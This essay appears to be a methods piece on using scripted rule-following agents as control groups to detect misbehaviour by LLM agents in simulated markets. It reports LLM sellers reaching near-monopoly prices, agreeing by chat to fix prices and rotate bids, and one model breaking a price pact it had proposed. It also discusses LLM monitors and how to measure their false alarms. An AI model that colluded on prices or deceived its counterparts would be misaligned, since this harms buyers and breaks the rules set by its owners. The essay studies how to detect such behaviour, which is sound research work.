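# Scripted agents as control groups for detecting misbehaviour in AI agents

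## What a scripted control agent is and what it could reveal

A scripted control agent is a simple program that follows fixed rules and never learns. It replaces an AI agent in an experiment so that researchers can see what happens without the AI. The AI agents are large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and people now use them to set prices, place bids and send messages on their behalf. Several LLMs in one environment sometimes do things as a group that nobody asked for, and it can be hard to tell whether the agents or the environment produced the result. One way to find out is to run scripts in the same environment and see whether the same result appears.

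Pricing gives the clearest example. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market in which four firms sell slightly different products that each cost 1.00 to make. An LLM sets each firm's price for 200 rounds. Its written instructions (the prompt) are to maximise long-run profit. They do not mention coordination, and the firms cannot communicate with one another. With four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, prices settled within 10 to 15 rounds and averaged 1.91 over the last 50 rounds, nearly twice the cost.

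Economists would compare that figure with the competitive and monopoly prices. The competitive price, at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone, is 1.33 in this market. The monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, is 2.05. The Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit between the two. Across all of Lee's markets, about a fifth of the notes that Claude sellers wrote to themselves contained "collude" or "collusion". This looks like a cartel, but coordination is only one of at least five ways to arrive at such a price.

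### Rival explanations for a high price

The market rules would produce some of the margin with any sellers. The competitive price is already a third above cost because the products are not perfect substitutes, and with two sellers instead of four it would be about 1.47. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that collusion between LLMs became harder to sustain as sellers were added, as classical theory predicts. High prices don't require a language model either, since even simple pricing algorithms can raise them, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025). In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues found that two copies of a standard learning algorithm called UCB stayed close to the price ceiling in a market where the cheaper seller takes every customer. Nearly all the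 other algorithms they tried in that market fell to the competitive price, so the outcome depends on the algorithm as well as the rules.

Lee's sellers all read the same instructions and the same table of past prices. If they all react to one number in the same way, their prices move together even though no seller is trying to influence another. Bichler and colleagues found that LLM sellers could keep prices high when they saw their rivals' raw price history and set a new price every round. Sellers that saw a summary of the history and updated their pricing only every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price. The two set-ups differed in more than the information, so comparing them doesn't show how much the information contributed.

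In Lee's experiment, sellers running on the same underlying model opened at the same price, exactly 3.00 for every Gemini seller and exactly 2.50 for every Claude seller. They had no history to read yet, so the match came from the model and the prompt, not from a response to rivals. The 2.50 is also the midpoint of the price range in the prompt, and Lee did not vary the range, so the model's habit is hard to separate from the prompt's cue. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price stayed at 3.00.

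LLM output is partly random, so identical markets can have different outcomes. Ten of Lee's 20 runs with four DeepSeek sellers ended near competitive profit, five ended near monopoly profit and five landed in between. Someone who ran that market only once could have reported either a cartel or healthy competition.

In real coordination, sellers keep prices up because each knows that undercutting would bring cuts in return. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found price patterns consistent with this in markets of two GPT-4 sellers, where one seller's cut tended to draw cuts from the other that faded over several rounds. Lee's evidence is less clear. A seller that drops to 1.50 while its three rivals hold the monopoly price raises its own profit that round from 0.20 to 0.34, so sellers have an incentive to undercut. Yet after round 30, Claude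 sellers answered a new undercut with a cut of their own only 18% of the time. They might be coordinating with little retaliation, or they might be copies of one model that have stopped changing their prices.

The price alone is not enough to distinguish between these. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* that different individual rules can produce the same group pattern in simulated societies, so the pattern alone does not identify its cause.

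### Scripts, learning algorithms and language models

A *scripted agent* follows rules that do not change with experience. One scripted seller might charge 1.40 in every round. Another might price one cent below the lowest rival price from the previous round, but never below 1.10. The second seller reacts to its rivals, but its reaction to a given price is the same in round 5 and round 150, and anyone can read it in the code. A script can also use random draws, as the "zero-intelligence" traders of experimental economics do when they pick prices.

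A *learning algorithm* is a program, such as Q-learning, that updates its behaviour from rewards. As a seller, it tries different prices, records what each earned and shifts towards the more profitable ones. This can be slow. When Bichler and colleagues paired algorithms that learn only from their own profits, the markets took between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle near the competitive price. Learning algorithms are awkward controls for detecting collusion because they can learn to collude themselves, as Q-learning sellers did in the earlier work on which Fish and colleagues built their experiment.

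An *LLM agent* is a large language model that chooses actions in an environment. Its weights, the numbers set during training, usually stay fixed while it works, like the code of a script, but the text it receives, its context, changes. Each call to an LLM is a separate computation that retains nothing from the previous one, so Fish and colleagues included in each prompt the prices of the last 100 rounds and the "plans and insights" that the model had written the round before. The model can therefore set a different price in round 200 than in round 1, even though its weights are the same.

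These notes affect the prices. Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs to an earlier round, replaced the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the model choose again. Prices were substantially higher. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) instead erased the memory of pairs of LLM agents that had started approving each other's unverified work. Erasing all of it ended the practice in every case, but erasing only part of it often did not.

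### Coordination, strategy and drift

Scripts can help to expose three kinds of behaviour, and each calls for holding something different constant.

*Emergent coordination* is joint behaviour that no one instructed and that depends on the agents responding to one another. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, three LLM sellers and three LLM buyers traded for eight rounds with an optional chat channel. The prompts explained how to send messages but did not suggest what to use them for. The sellers used them to agree on minimum prices and to take turns. "Let's rotate who gets the high bid," wrote one running on Grok 4. Measuring the effect of such agreements would require a scripted version with the same costs, buyers and auction rules, but with sellers whose rules prevent them from responding to one another. The experiment had no scripted sellers, so although its chat logs are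 good evidence that the sellers made agreements, they are weak evidence of how far the agreements raised prices.

Without chat logs, it is hard to tell whether agents are coordinating at all. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) applied several statistical tests to groups of LLMs, and the tests disagreed for some groups. In one set of groups, one test was positive for only 3.3%, below the 5% expected by chance, but a corrected analysis of the same groups pointed to emergence under one of three prompts.

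*Strategic deviation* occurs when an agent departs from the expected or permitted behaviour because of how it expects others to respond. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which the company Andon Labs had three LLMs run competing vending machines for a simulated year, with email between them. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, waited for the others to agree, and cut its own price to $2.14. Scripted rivals could keep the competing price constant. They could promise to charge $2.15 and then do so in one set of runs, and charge $2.15 without any promise in another. A model that goes to $2.14 in both sets is just undercutting, while one that does so only after getting the promise is using the promise as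 part of its plan.

*Drift* is change over time in how an agent responds to the same situation. In Lee's markets, Gemini sellers answered a new undercut with a price cut 51% of the time in the first 30 rounds and 22% of the time later. This may be drift, but the situation had also changed, since prices had come down and most rivals had gone quiet. A scripted rival could make the same cut from the same price in round 10 and in round 150, so that only the LLM seller's response would vary. Lee also collected the runs on two separate days and could not rule out that a provider had altered its model overnight. Using scripted sellers on both days would at least have shown whether the market software was behaving the same way.

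### Control groups and counterfactuals

A control group is the part of an experiment that goes without the thing under study, such as the patients in a drug trial who take a placebo. In a simulated market, the control is a *control world*, a complete run with the same rules and starting conditions in which scripts set every price. It approximates the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without the LLM agents. Nobody can observe that directly in a real market, but a simulation gets closer because a researcher can start the same market twice.

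A control explains more when fewer things change with it. Liu and colleagues add a single behavioural rule to their LLM agents and keep the model, the agents' profiles, the starting conditions and the order of interaction fixed, so a difference in outcome points to that rule. Replacing LLMs with scripts removes the model's habits, its memory and its responses to rivals all at once. If four scripts settle at 1.35 where four Claude sellers settle at 1.91, the market rules alone cannot explain the difference, but the shared model, the shared information and coordination all remain possible explanations.

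The choice of script matters too. The closest precedent for the method, *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), sensibly compared LLM agents with a range of scripts instead of a single arbitrary one. It placed LLM agents and rule-based agents in the same game about sustainability, with the same initial resources. The rule-based agents followed explicit numerical preferences for producing and for attacking, which were the same for every agent in a run but varied between runs.

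Two further kinds of control check the test itself. A *negative control* is a run in which the suspected behaviour cannot occur, so any alarm is false. For example, four scripted sellers that read their prices from lists drawn up beforehand cannot respond to one another, so a collusion test that flags them is faulty. It is easy to assume wrongly that a setup rules out the behaviour. Some games in the auction experiment blocked messages between sellers, but these were not negative controls for price-fixing because sellers made price deals with buyers.

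A *positive control* is a run in which someone has planted the behaviour the test is meant to detect, so if the test raises no alarm, it has failed. For example, four scripted agents could hold the price at 2.05 and punish any undercutting by charging 1.33 for ten rounds. A test that misses this is unlikely to detect anything subtler.

Economists have used computer players in experiments for more than five decades. *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (March, 2019) reviewed 90 such studies and found that experimenters had mostly used the programs to gain tighter control.

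### Controls, baselines and monitors

Papers on AI agents often include simple programs as a *performance baseline*, a weak opponent to beat, rather than as a control. Bichler and colleagues use non-LLM sellers partly for this purpose, and their LLM sellers earned more than the standard learning algorithms they faced. That result helps a firm decide whether to pay for an LLM, but it does not show what prices would have been without one, because the other sellers were reacting to the LLM. When they matched LLMs against simple undercutting rules, the LLMs set high prices, the rules priced just below them, and both stayed well above cost, so the scripts were charging high prices because of the LLMs. An added program can also push prices down. When Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, introduced a random entrant into a market of LLM sellers, prices fell below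 the competitive benchmark.

A *monitor* is a system that watches the agents and raises an alarm. In the auction experiment, a separate LLM read the logs and gave each game an "illegality score" out of ten. The share of games scoring seven or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4.

A scripted control can show how often the same monitor raises an alarm over sellers that are incapable of colluding. Without that false-alarm rate, it is hard to interpret 75% or 19%.

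### Different does not mean wrong

A difference in behaviour between LLM agents and scripts does not by itself show that the LLM agents did anything wrong. Some of the LLM sellers that Bichler and colleagues tested made more money than learning algorithms by charging less, which is what competition is supposed to reward. When GPT-5.6 Sol broke its word to the other vending machines, its customers saved a cent.

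Lee's GPT sellers are a harder case. Their average price, 2.62, was the highest of any market in the experiment, so a comparison with scripts on price alone would flag them first. But they had priced above the monopoly level and driven customers away, and they scored −0.15 on a profit index where 0 is competitive profit and 1 is monopoly profit. Their notes hardly ever mentioned cooperation. Although they failed to make the profits of a cartel, buyers still paid more than an effective cartel would have charged.

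Whether any of this counts as misbehaviour depends on a standard from outside the experiment, such as a law, a marketplace's rules or the instructions of the agent's owner. Researchers disagree on the standard even for prices. Fish and colleagues use a broad definition of algorithmic collusion, which covers any case where learning algorithms reach prices above the competitive level without being designed to. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its meaning in competition law, which generally requires an agreement, as Lee notes. The four Claude sellers at 1.91 easily meet the broad definition, but it is much less clear that a court would find an agreement among them, since they never exchanged a message.

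## Where to put the scripted agents: separate worlds, swaps and mixed worlds

A researcher could run four copies of a scripted seller alone, replace one Claude seller with a scripted one, or have two scripted sellers and two Claude sellers compete for the same customers. These designs answer different questions. To distinguish them, let s be the share of agents in a world that are LLMs, and let Y(s) be that world's outcome, such as its average price. Y(0) is the outcome with scripts alone and Y(1) is the outcome with LLMs alone. For Lee's four Claude sellers, Y(1) was 1.91.

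### A separate world of scripts

A control world supplies Y(0), so Y(1) − Y(0) is the effect of replacing every scripted agent in the market with an LLM. This comparison tests whether the environment would have produced the result without the LLMs.

A laptop can run thousands of scripted worlds, but LLM worlds take far more computation. One run of Lee's market requires at least 800 model calls (four sellers over 200 rounds), and it yields only one observation because the sellers' prices depend on one another.

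Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested whether such dependence extends to topics the agents have not discussed. They made eight copies of a Qwen model, gave each a private brief about how to divide a public budget, and had the copies talk in pairs for 30 rounds. Every copy answered a short personality questionnaire before and after the talks. The answers of copies that talked moved 0.92 points further, summed over five traits, than those of copies with the same briefs that never talked. The difference was only about 0.18 of a point per trait, but it meant the copies were not independent even on an unrelated topic. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat each group of eight as one data point.

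The gap between Y(1) and Y(0) does not show which LLM agent caused it, or whether the agents had to interact to produce it. Zheng and colleagues addressed the second problem with a further control, in which copies wrote privately, with no partner, for as many model calls as the talking copies used. Their answers moved 0.69 points further than those of copies that neither talked nor wrote privately. So about three quarters of the apparent effect of conversation occurred without any conversation, and the remainder was small enough to be due to chance. A control world of scripts could not have revealed this, because it removes the private writing along with the conversation.

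### Swapping one agent

A swap replaces one or a few agents in the LLM world with scripts. With four sellers, replacing one gives Y(1) − Y(0.75), the difference that seller makes when the other three are LLMs. This is useful when the agents are not alike, say because one runs on a different model or has a tool that the others lack. A researcher can also put one LLM seller among three scripts, which gives Y(0.25) − Y(0). To test an agent's motives, a researcher can replace all of its partners with scripts.

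In a simulation, the researcher can rewind a finished run, as Fish and colleagues did, and make the swap halfway through. Two copies of a market could then share their first 100 rounds and differ afterwards only in who sets the fourth seller's price, which would remove much of the luck from the comparison.

Testing every combination of scripts and LLMs quickly requires many worlds: 16 for four distinguishable seats and 1,024 for ten. Changing only one seat at a time requires fewer worlds but can miss a group effect. For example, if any three of four LLM sellers are enough to keep prices up, replacing any one of them with a script will leave prices unchanged, and the test will wrongly suggest that none of the four contributes to the high prices.

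The threshold can be sharp in experiments on conventions. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), groups of LLM agents settled on a shared convention, and the researchers then added very simple scripted agents that always used a different one. The whole population switched when the share of these committed agents exceeded a critical level, and ended in a mixed state when it was lower. The critical share was 2% in one case with Llama 3 70B and 67% in one with Llama 2 70B, and it also depended on which convention the committed agents used. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) located the threshold by running 200 populations at each share and finding the smallest share at which half of them flipped. Because the threshold can be sharp, finding no effect after replacing 1% of agents reveals very little about the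 effect of replacing 5%.

A swap also cannot separate what the removed agent did from how the other agents reacted to its replacement. If the price falls after a script replaces the fourth LLM, that LLM may have been keeping the price high, or the other three may be responding to an unfamiliar rival.

### Scripts and LLMs in one market

Any partial swap produces a mixed world, where the scripted agents can also be compared directly with the LLM agents. Both groups meet the same customers, shocks and software faults, and each run supplies data on both. A firm can use this comparison to learn whether an LLM would earn more than a script in the market as it stands, but the comparison doesn't measure how the LLMs have changed the market.

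A small invented case makes the problem plain. A hundred buyers each want one bottle per round. They buy from the cheapest seller, at any price up to 2.00, and sellers with equal prices share them equally. A bottle costs the seller 1.00. There are four sellers, and any LLM among them charges 1.90. The scripts open at 1.30, and there are two versions. The "follower" charges whatever its dearest rival charged in the previous round, while the "fixed" script stays at 1.30. Once prices have settled, each round looks like this:

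| Sellers | Profit per LLM seller | Profit per scripted seller | Total paid by buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 scripts of either version | – | 7.50 | 130 |
| 2 LLMs, 2 followers | 22.50 | 22.50 | 190 |
| 2 LLMs, 2 fixed scripts | 0 | 15.00 | 130 |
| 4 LLMs | 22.50 | – | 190 |

With followers, the LLM and scripted sellers earn exactly the same, so comparing them within the market shows no difference. Yet buyers pay 60 more per round than they would in a market of scripts, and the LLM sellers have raised the scripts' profits along with their own. With fixed scripts, the same comparison shows a large difference, −15.00, although the buyers have lost nothing.

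The arithmetic behind this is general. Write L(s) for the average outcome of the LLM agents in a mixed world and S(s) for that of the scripted agents. Then

Y(1) − Y(0) = [L(s) − S(s)] + [S(s) − Y(0)] + [Y(1) − L(s)].

The first bracket is the difference between LLM agents and scripts inside the mixed world. The second is the effect of the LLM agents' presence on the scripts, and the third is the effect on LLM agents of removing the remaining scripts. If Y is profit per seller, the follower market gives 15 = 0 + 15 + 0, and the fixed-script market gives 15 = −15 + 7.50 + 22.50. A researcher who runs only the mixed world can measure only the first bracket. Measuring the second also requires a control world, and measuring the third requires a world of LLM agents alone.

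Swaps can also mislead in this market. Replacing one of the four LLM sellers with a follower leaves the price at 1.90, which suggests that the LLM had no influence. Replacing it with a fixed script, which sells to every customer at 1.30, suggests that the LLM caused the whole overcharge. The LLM sellers behave identically in both tests, so the difference comes from the choice of script.

Real LLM sellers would not keep charging 1.90 while another seller took all the customers, so actual results will be less tidy. But in the markets where Bichler and colleagues matched LLMs against undercutting rules, comparing the two groups' prices would also have shown a small gap and missed most of what happened.

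### Why an ordinary split fails

Technology companies face this problem in A/B testing, where they randomly divide users between two versions of a product and compare the groups. They usually want to measure the *global treatment effect*, which *When Does Interference Matter?* (Johari, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines as the difference in total sales between a market entirely in treatment and one entirely in control, or Y(1) − Y(0) in the notation used here. An ordinary A/B test estimates this effect by comparing the groups within one market, which works if no user's treatment affects anyone else.

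In a marketplace, treating one group usually affects the other. *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) explains that treated and untreated customers draw on the same supply, so each purchase by one group leaves less for the other. Similarly, if a treatment leads some sellers to cut prices, they take demand from the untreated sellers, and comparing the two groups counts the same customers twice, once as a gain and once as a loss. *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (2020) cites an eBay email experiment in which ignoring such interference roughly doubled the estimate. *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (2020) cites a simulation in which the overestimate was 50%.

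The best direct measurement of interference comes from Airbnb. In *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025) ran two simultaneous experiments testing a higher fee for hosts. They grouped similar listings into clusters. In a quarter of the clusters, they randomized the fee separately for each listing, and in the rest, they randomized it for whole clusters. In the listing-level experiment, the higher fee appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing. Randomizing by cluster removed 19.76% of that estimated effect. The true share due to interference is probably larger, because some guests still choose between listings in different clusters.

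Holtz and colleagues also checked whether hosts were copying one another. Only 13.3% of hosts had searched their own area for specific dates within a month, so the researchers concluded that the interference came mainly from guests choosing between listings. In a simulated market, by contrast, LLM sellers' prompts usually contain every rival's last price. The LLM sellers can affect a scripted seller through customers' choices, and also directly if the script reads prices too.

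The direction of the error depends on how the two groups affect each other. Competition for customers tends to widen the difference between them, so a split exaggerates the effect, as at Airbnb and eBay. If one group imitates the other, the difference shrinks and a split understates the effect, as with the followers. Both can happen in a mixed market of LLMs and price-reading scripts, and the researcher will not know in advance which is stronger.

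Johari and colleagues argue convincingly that companies can sometimes leave the bias uncorrected. If a treatment moves customers in the same direction in every state of the market, the ordinary test raises false alarms no more often than it should, and it detects real effects more often than tests that correct for interference. That may be enough for a company deciding only whether to launch a feature. The condition is hard to meet here, though, because an LLM seller might charge more than the script when rivals' prices are high and less when they are low. Johari and colleagues found that when a treatment's effect changes sign like this, the ordinary test could be arbitrarily bad, both in false alarms and in missed effects.

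### A/A tests

An A/A test gives both groups the same treatment, so any difference between them is due to chance or a fault. For a mixed world, the researcher would fill every seat with the same script, randomly label half of them "LLM", and run the planned analysis. If the sellers labelled "LLM" consistently do better than the others, the software or the statistical analysis is faulty. Perhaps the analysis treats every round as independent, or the program always breaks ties in favour of the first seat.

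An A/A test can pass even when the groups interfere with each other. Identical groups take customers from each other at the same rate, so the effects cancel on average. Johari and colleagues proved that false alarms in A/A tests stay at the expected rate however the observations depend on one another. The follower market above would pass any number of A/A tests, and its overcharge of 60 per round would still go undetected.

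A single A/A test also gives little information about the false-alarm rate, because its result is just one yes or no. In *Evaluating Variance Estimates with Relative Efficiency*, Karhadkar, Klys and colleagues (2025) calculate that, for a test designed to raise false alarms 10% of the time, it takes about 2,500 A/A tests to estimate the real rate to within one percentage point with 90% confidence. Running that many is feasible with scripts but rarely will be with LLM agents, which is a practical reason to do this part of the checking in scripted worlds.

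### Randomising whole worlds, or switching over time

The cleanest way to avoid interference is to randomise whole worlds. Each run is randomly assigned either four scripts or four LLMs, no buyer or seller belongs to two runs, and the analysis compares runs. Airbnb's clusters approximate this design, but Holtz and colleagues warn that clustering substantially reduces statistical power because there are far fewer clusters than listings. A simulation also has fewer worlds than agents, but researchers can add more runs. They also have to keep the runs from sharing anything, such as a memory file, that would let agents in one run affect agents in another.

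A live market has no spare copy, so the usual substitute is a *switchback*, which alternates the entire market between two conditions in a random order. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) traces the idea to a 1941 study that alternated the diets of dairy cows and measured their milk. In the modern version, according to *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020), practitioners switch a whole city between conditions. Everyone is under the same condition at any moment, so the groups cannot take customers from each other.

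Agents that take turns in the same market can still affect each other. After a week of LLM pricing, a scripted seller that follows its rivals will open its own week at the LLMs' prices. LLM agents carry over even more, because they keep their notes and price histories unless someone removes them. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes a similar problem in ordinary conversations with LLMs, where the prompts and replies at one step change how both user and model behave later.

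The standard remedy is a *burn-in*, in which the analysis discards the first few periods after each switch. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* shows that without one, the error can shrink no faster than the cube root of the experiment's length, so halving it takes at least eight times as long, compared with four times for independent observations. But a burn-in leaves less data to analyse. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) describes the trade-off between switching often, which keeps the conditions balanced over time, and waiting long enough for earlier effects to fade. *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2020) points out that if a feature needs a week to show its effect, each block has to last at least a week, and the experiment can run for months.

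If a 200-round market switches between LLMs and scripted agents every 25 rounds, and the analysis drops the first ten rounds of each block, 120 rounds of prices remain but they come from only eight blocks. There are just 70 ways to assign four of the eight blocks to the LLMs, so even the most lopsided result possible would occur by chance about once in 70 experiments. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) makes the general point that switchbacks produce many observations but relatively few independent assignments. Separate worlds are nearly always better for anyone who can restart the market from the beginning.

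### Scripts change the group they join

Scripted agents also affect LLM agents, and two recent experiments give a sense of how much.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, had groups of ten agents play a public goods game. In each of ten rounds, every agent chose how much of its wealth to put into a common pot. The pot tripled and was split equally among all ten, so each token returned only 0.3 to its giver, although everyone would be richer if everyone gave. Each group contained zero, one or two "anchoring agents", scripts that always gave everything. The researchers tested each number of scripts with three models, with public or anonymous contributions, and with a known or unknown end to the game. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 108 sessions.

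Without anchors, contributions fell by about 3.1 percentage points per round, according to the study's regression. With one anchor in a group of ten, they fell by only about 0.2 points per round, and with two they rose by about 1.2. These figures describe the LLM agents, since the analysis left out the anchors' own contributions. This is a strong warning for anyone planning a swap, because a single scripted agent nearly stopped the decline that a researcher might have wanted to study.

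Each round the LLM agents also predicted what the others would give, and in groups with anchors they gave less relative to their own predictions, which Hu and colleagues call strategic free-riding. The agents therefore did not become more generous in every sense. Hu and colleagues also report that agents in groups with two anchors underestimated the others' contributions. The anchors' own contributions may explain some of that underestimation. If every LLM agent gives half its wealth, adding two anchors raises the average contribution of the others from 50% to 61%, so an agent that still predicted 50% would now be underestimating.

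Afterwards each agent played one round with nine supposed strangers and no anchors, keeping only a summary of its beliefs. The share of anchors in its earlier group made no significant difference overall, though GPT-4.1 gave more if that group had two anchors and public contributions. Most of the anchors' influence seems to have ended once they were gone. This gives switchbacks only limited support, because the researchers had wiped nearly all of the agents' memory, which a live system would not do.

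An always-generous script is an extreme case, whereas one that chooses at random sends the other agents no message. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) placed 625 copies of Llama 4 on a grid, where each played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 each, two defectors earned nothing, and a defector facing a cooperator earned 10. The researchers then replaced 20% of the agents with random scripts to imitate human players who seem to have no stable strategy.

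The averages include the random agents, so some of the change comes from those agents' own choices. The all-LLM grid cooperated 29.1% of the time. Replacing a fifth of its agents with random ones that cooperate half the time would raise that to 33.3%, even if the remaining LLM agents behaved exactly as before.

Another of their measures shows that the LLM agents did change. In the all-LLM grid, agents repeated their previous choice 57.9% of the time. Random agents do so half the time, so adding them should have lowered the average to 56.3% if the LLM agents had behaved as before. The average instead rose to 63.3%, so the remaining LLM agents must have repeated their choices about 67% of the time. When the researchers reshuffled everyone's neighbours each round, adding random agents moved the average from 61.0% to 58.9%, almost exactly what mixing alone predicts. On the grid, random agents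 therefore seem to have affected the LLM agents only when the same neighbours kept meeting. Most conditions had just one run, so this finding is tentative.

Both experiments suggest reporting the LLM agents' results separately from the scripts', and treating even a random script as a participant with influence.

### Varying the share step by step

If a few scripts can have this much effect, a comparison at one value of s may mislead, so it makes sense to try several. Melting Pot, a set of multi-agent games from DeepMind, is an early precedent. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) puts the agents under test into a familiar game with a "background population" of bots they have never met. The tested agents are the majority in "resident" mode and the minority in "visitor" mode. In a third mode, every player is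 a copy of one agent, to test what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

Melting Pot tests whether learning agents can cope with unfamiliar partners. Its background bots learned most of their behaviour through reinforcement learning before the test, so they are not strictly scripted, though the designers joined some of that behaviour together with simple hand-written rules. The results are still relevant to the choice of s. Some agents that scored well when training with their own kind scored close to random among strangers, who exploited them because they had learned only to cooperate. Leibo and colleagues also proposed measuring the background population's rewards, to see whether the tested agents were doing well at others' expense. This measure is S(s), which the follower market showed is missing from an ordinary split. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues,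 2022) expanded the suite to more than 250 test scenarios. Some of the same researchers later took part in a contest for LLM agents, which Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer model for scripted controls. It simulates a financial market that begins with "noise traders", scripts that buy and sell random amounts. The researchers replaced a growing share of these scripts with LLM traders until none were left. One experiment used shares s of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 a third of the way through the simulation and fell to 90 after another third. The outcome Y(s) was the average distance between the market price and the true value.

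With a reliable signal of the true value, the distance shrank steadily as the share of LLM traders rose, for all three models tested. In a market of LLMs alone, it was between 1.33 and 2.10. The researchers then added eight pieces of commentary to every LLM trader's prompt in each round, all claiming that the signal was 25 to 30% too high. This made the distance grow with the LLM share, reaching five to seven times the level of the noise-only market when all traders were LLMs. Mixed and inconsistent commentary did not have this effect, so extra text alone was not the cause.

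The design has two strengths that are easy to copy. It measures the market as a whole, so it does not matter whether the noise traders gain or lose from trading with the LLMs. It also produces a curve, which would show any threshold. In addition, the noise traders ignore prices, so the LLM traders cannot influence their behaviour, which removes one way the two groups could interfere with each other. The evidence is weaker than the design, with five runs per condition in the first experiment and three in the second.

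The baseline is also a problem because the LLM traders saw a signal of the asset's true value and the noise traders did not use one. Replacing one with the other therefore changes both the kind of trader and the information in the market, and the improvement in the first experiment could have come largely from the information. A script that bought when the price was below the signal and sold when it was above might have done just as well.

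## Writing the script: how simple the control agent should be

As the noise traders show, the meaning of a comparison depends on the script the researcher chooses. The table lists six kinds of script in rough order of sophistication, using a seller in a pricing market as the example.

| Script | What it does as a seller | If it reproduces the LLM result, the result does not require |
|---|---|---|
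| Uniformly random | Draws any permitted price | Any aim at all |
| Random within a budget | Draws any price at or above its cost | Any aim beyond avoiding a loss |
| Fixed action | Charges 1.40 in every round | Any reaction to events |
| Short-sighted best response | Charges what would have earned most against last round's prices | Looking ahead to rivals' responses |
| Reciprocal rule | Keeps its price up until a rival cuts, then copies the cut | Planning, or memory beyond one round |
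| Fitted rule | Charges what a formula estimated from the LLM sellers' own data predicts | Whatever the formula leaves out |

Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, reviews research on random traders and explains the logic behind the first two rows. If real markets show an effect that markets of random traders lack, the market rules alone cannot have produced it. If random traders do reproduce an effect, it doesn't require strategy, but strategy may still have produced it in the real markets.

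A random script is not fully neutral, because its average price reflects the range the experimenter chose and provides almost no information about competition. In Lee's pricing experiment, the midpoint of the price range in the prompt was 2.50, so sellers drawing uniformly from that range would post 2.50 on average. This is well above the monopoly price of 2.05 and would make the Claude sellers, at 1.91, look highly competitive. Forbidding prices below cost could only raise the random average.

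Fixed prices have a similar weakness, since the researcher picks the level, but they help isolate the effects of the rest of the environment. If profits still vary from round to round when every price is fixed, the variation comes from the customers.

A short-sighted best responder is usually the most informative control for suspected price-fixing. It pursues its own profit competently but ignores what its rivals will do next. If four such sellers settle on a price in Lee's market, it must be the competitive price of 1.33. A gap between 1.33 and 1.91 rules out competent, short-sighted self-interest as the explanation, but not incompetence, which seems to be why Lee's GPT sellers priced above the monopoly level.

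The best-known reciprocal rule is *tit for tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Two tit-for-tat agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma always cooperate, although each remembers only one move. Lasting cooperation between two LLM agents is therefore poor evidence that either is planning. But if the agents behave like a reciprocal script, that does not rule out misbehaviour, because the script can itself sustain the behaviour under investigation. Price-matching scripts and learning algorithms pose the same problem in pricing.

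This problem is worst with fitted rules. A formula estimated from colluding sellers will produce collusive prices, so the gap between the LLM world and its control will disappear. A fitted rule can show that the LLMs' behaviour is simple enough to write down, but that doesn't rule out collusion.

### Random traders in a double auction

The most famous scripted control in economics is a random trader, and the long debate over it is the best available guide to what can go wrong with such controls.

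*The Importance of Structural Rationality* (Sunder, 2022) describes an experiment that grew out of a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University. The economist Shyam Sunder set up the course after the 1987 stock market crash, which many people blamed on computer trading, though he doubted this. His students wrote trading programs and wanted to compete against one of his. He and Dan Gode wrote a one-line strategy that named a random price, and the only condition was that the trade must not lose money. They filled a market with twelve copies, six buyers and six sellers. The copies scored around 99% on the usual measure of market performance, about the same as the human students. Gode and Sunder assumed that their software was faulty and spent months looking for the error. They found many bugs, but fixing them did not change the result.

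*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) reports an experiment using a *double auction*, in which buyers call out bids and sellers call out asking prices at any time. When a bid and an ask meet or cross, the two parties trade at whichever price came first. The experimenters privately told each buyer what a unit was worth to them and each seller what a unit would cost. A buyer who values a unit at 80 and pays 60 gains 20, and a seller with a cost of 50 gains 10 from the same trade. *Allocative efficiency* is the sum of all such gains divided by the largest sum that any set of trades could have achieved.

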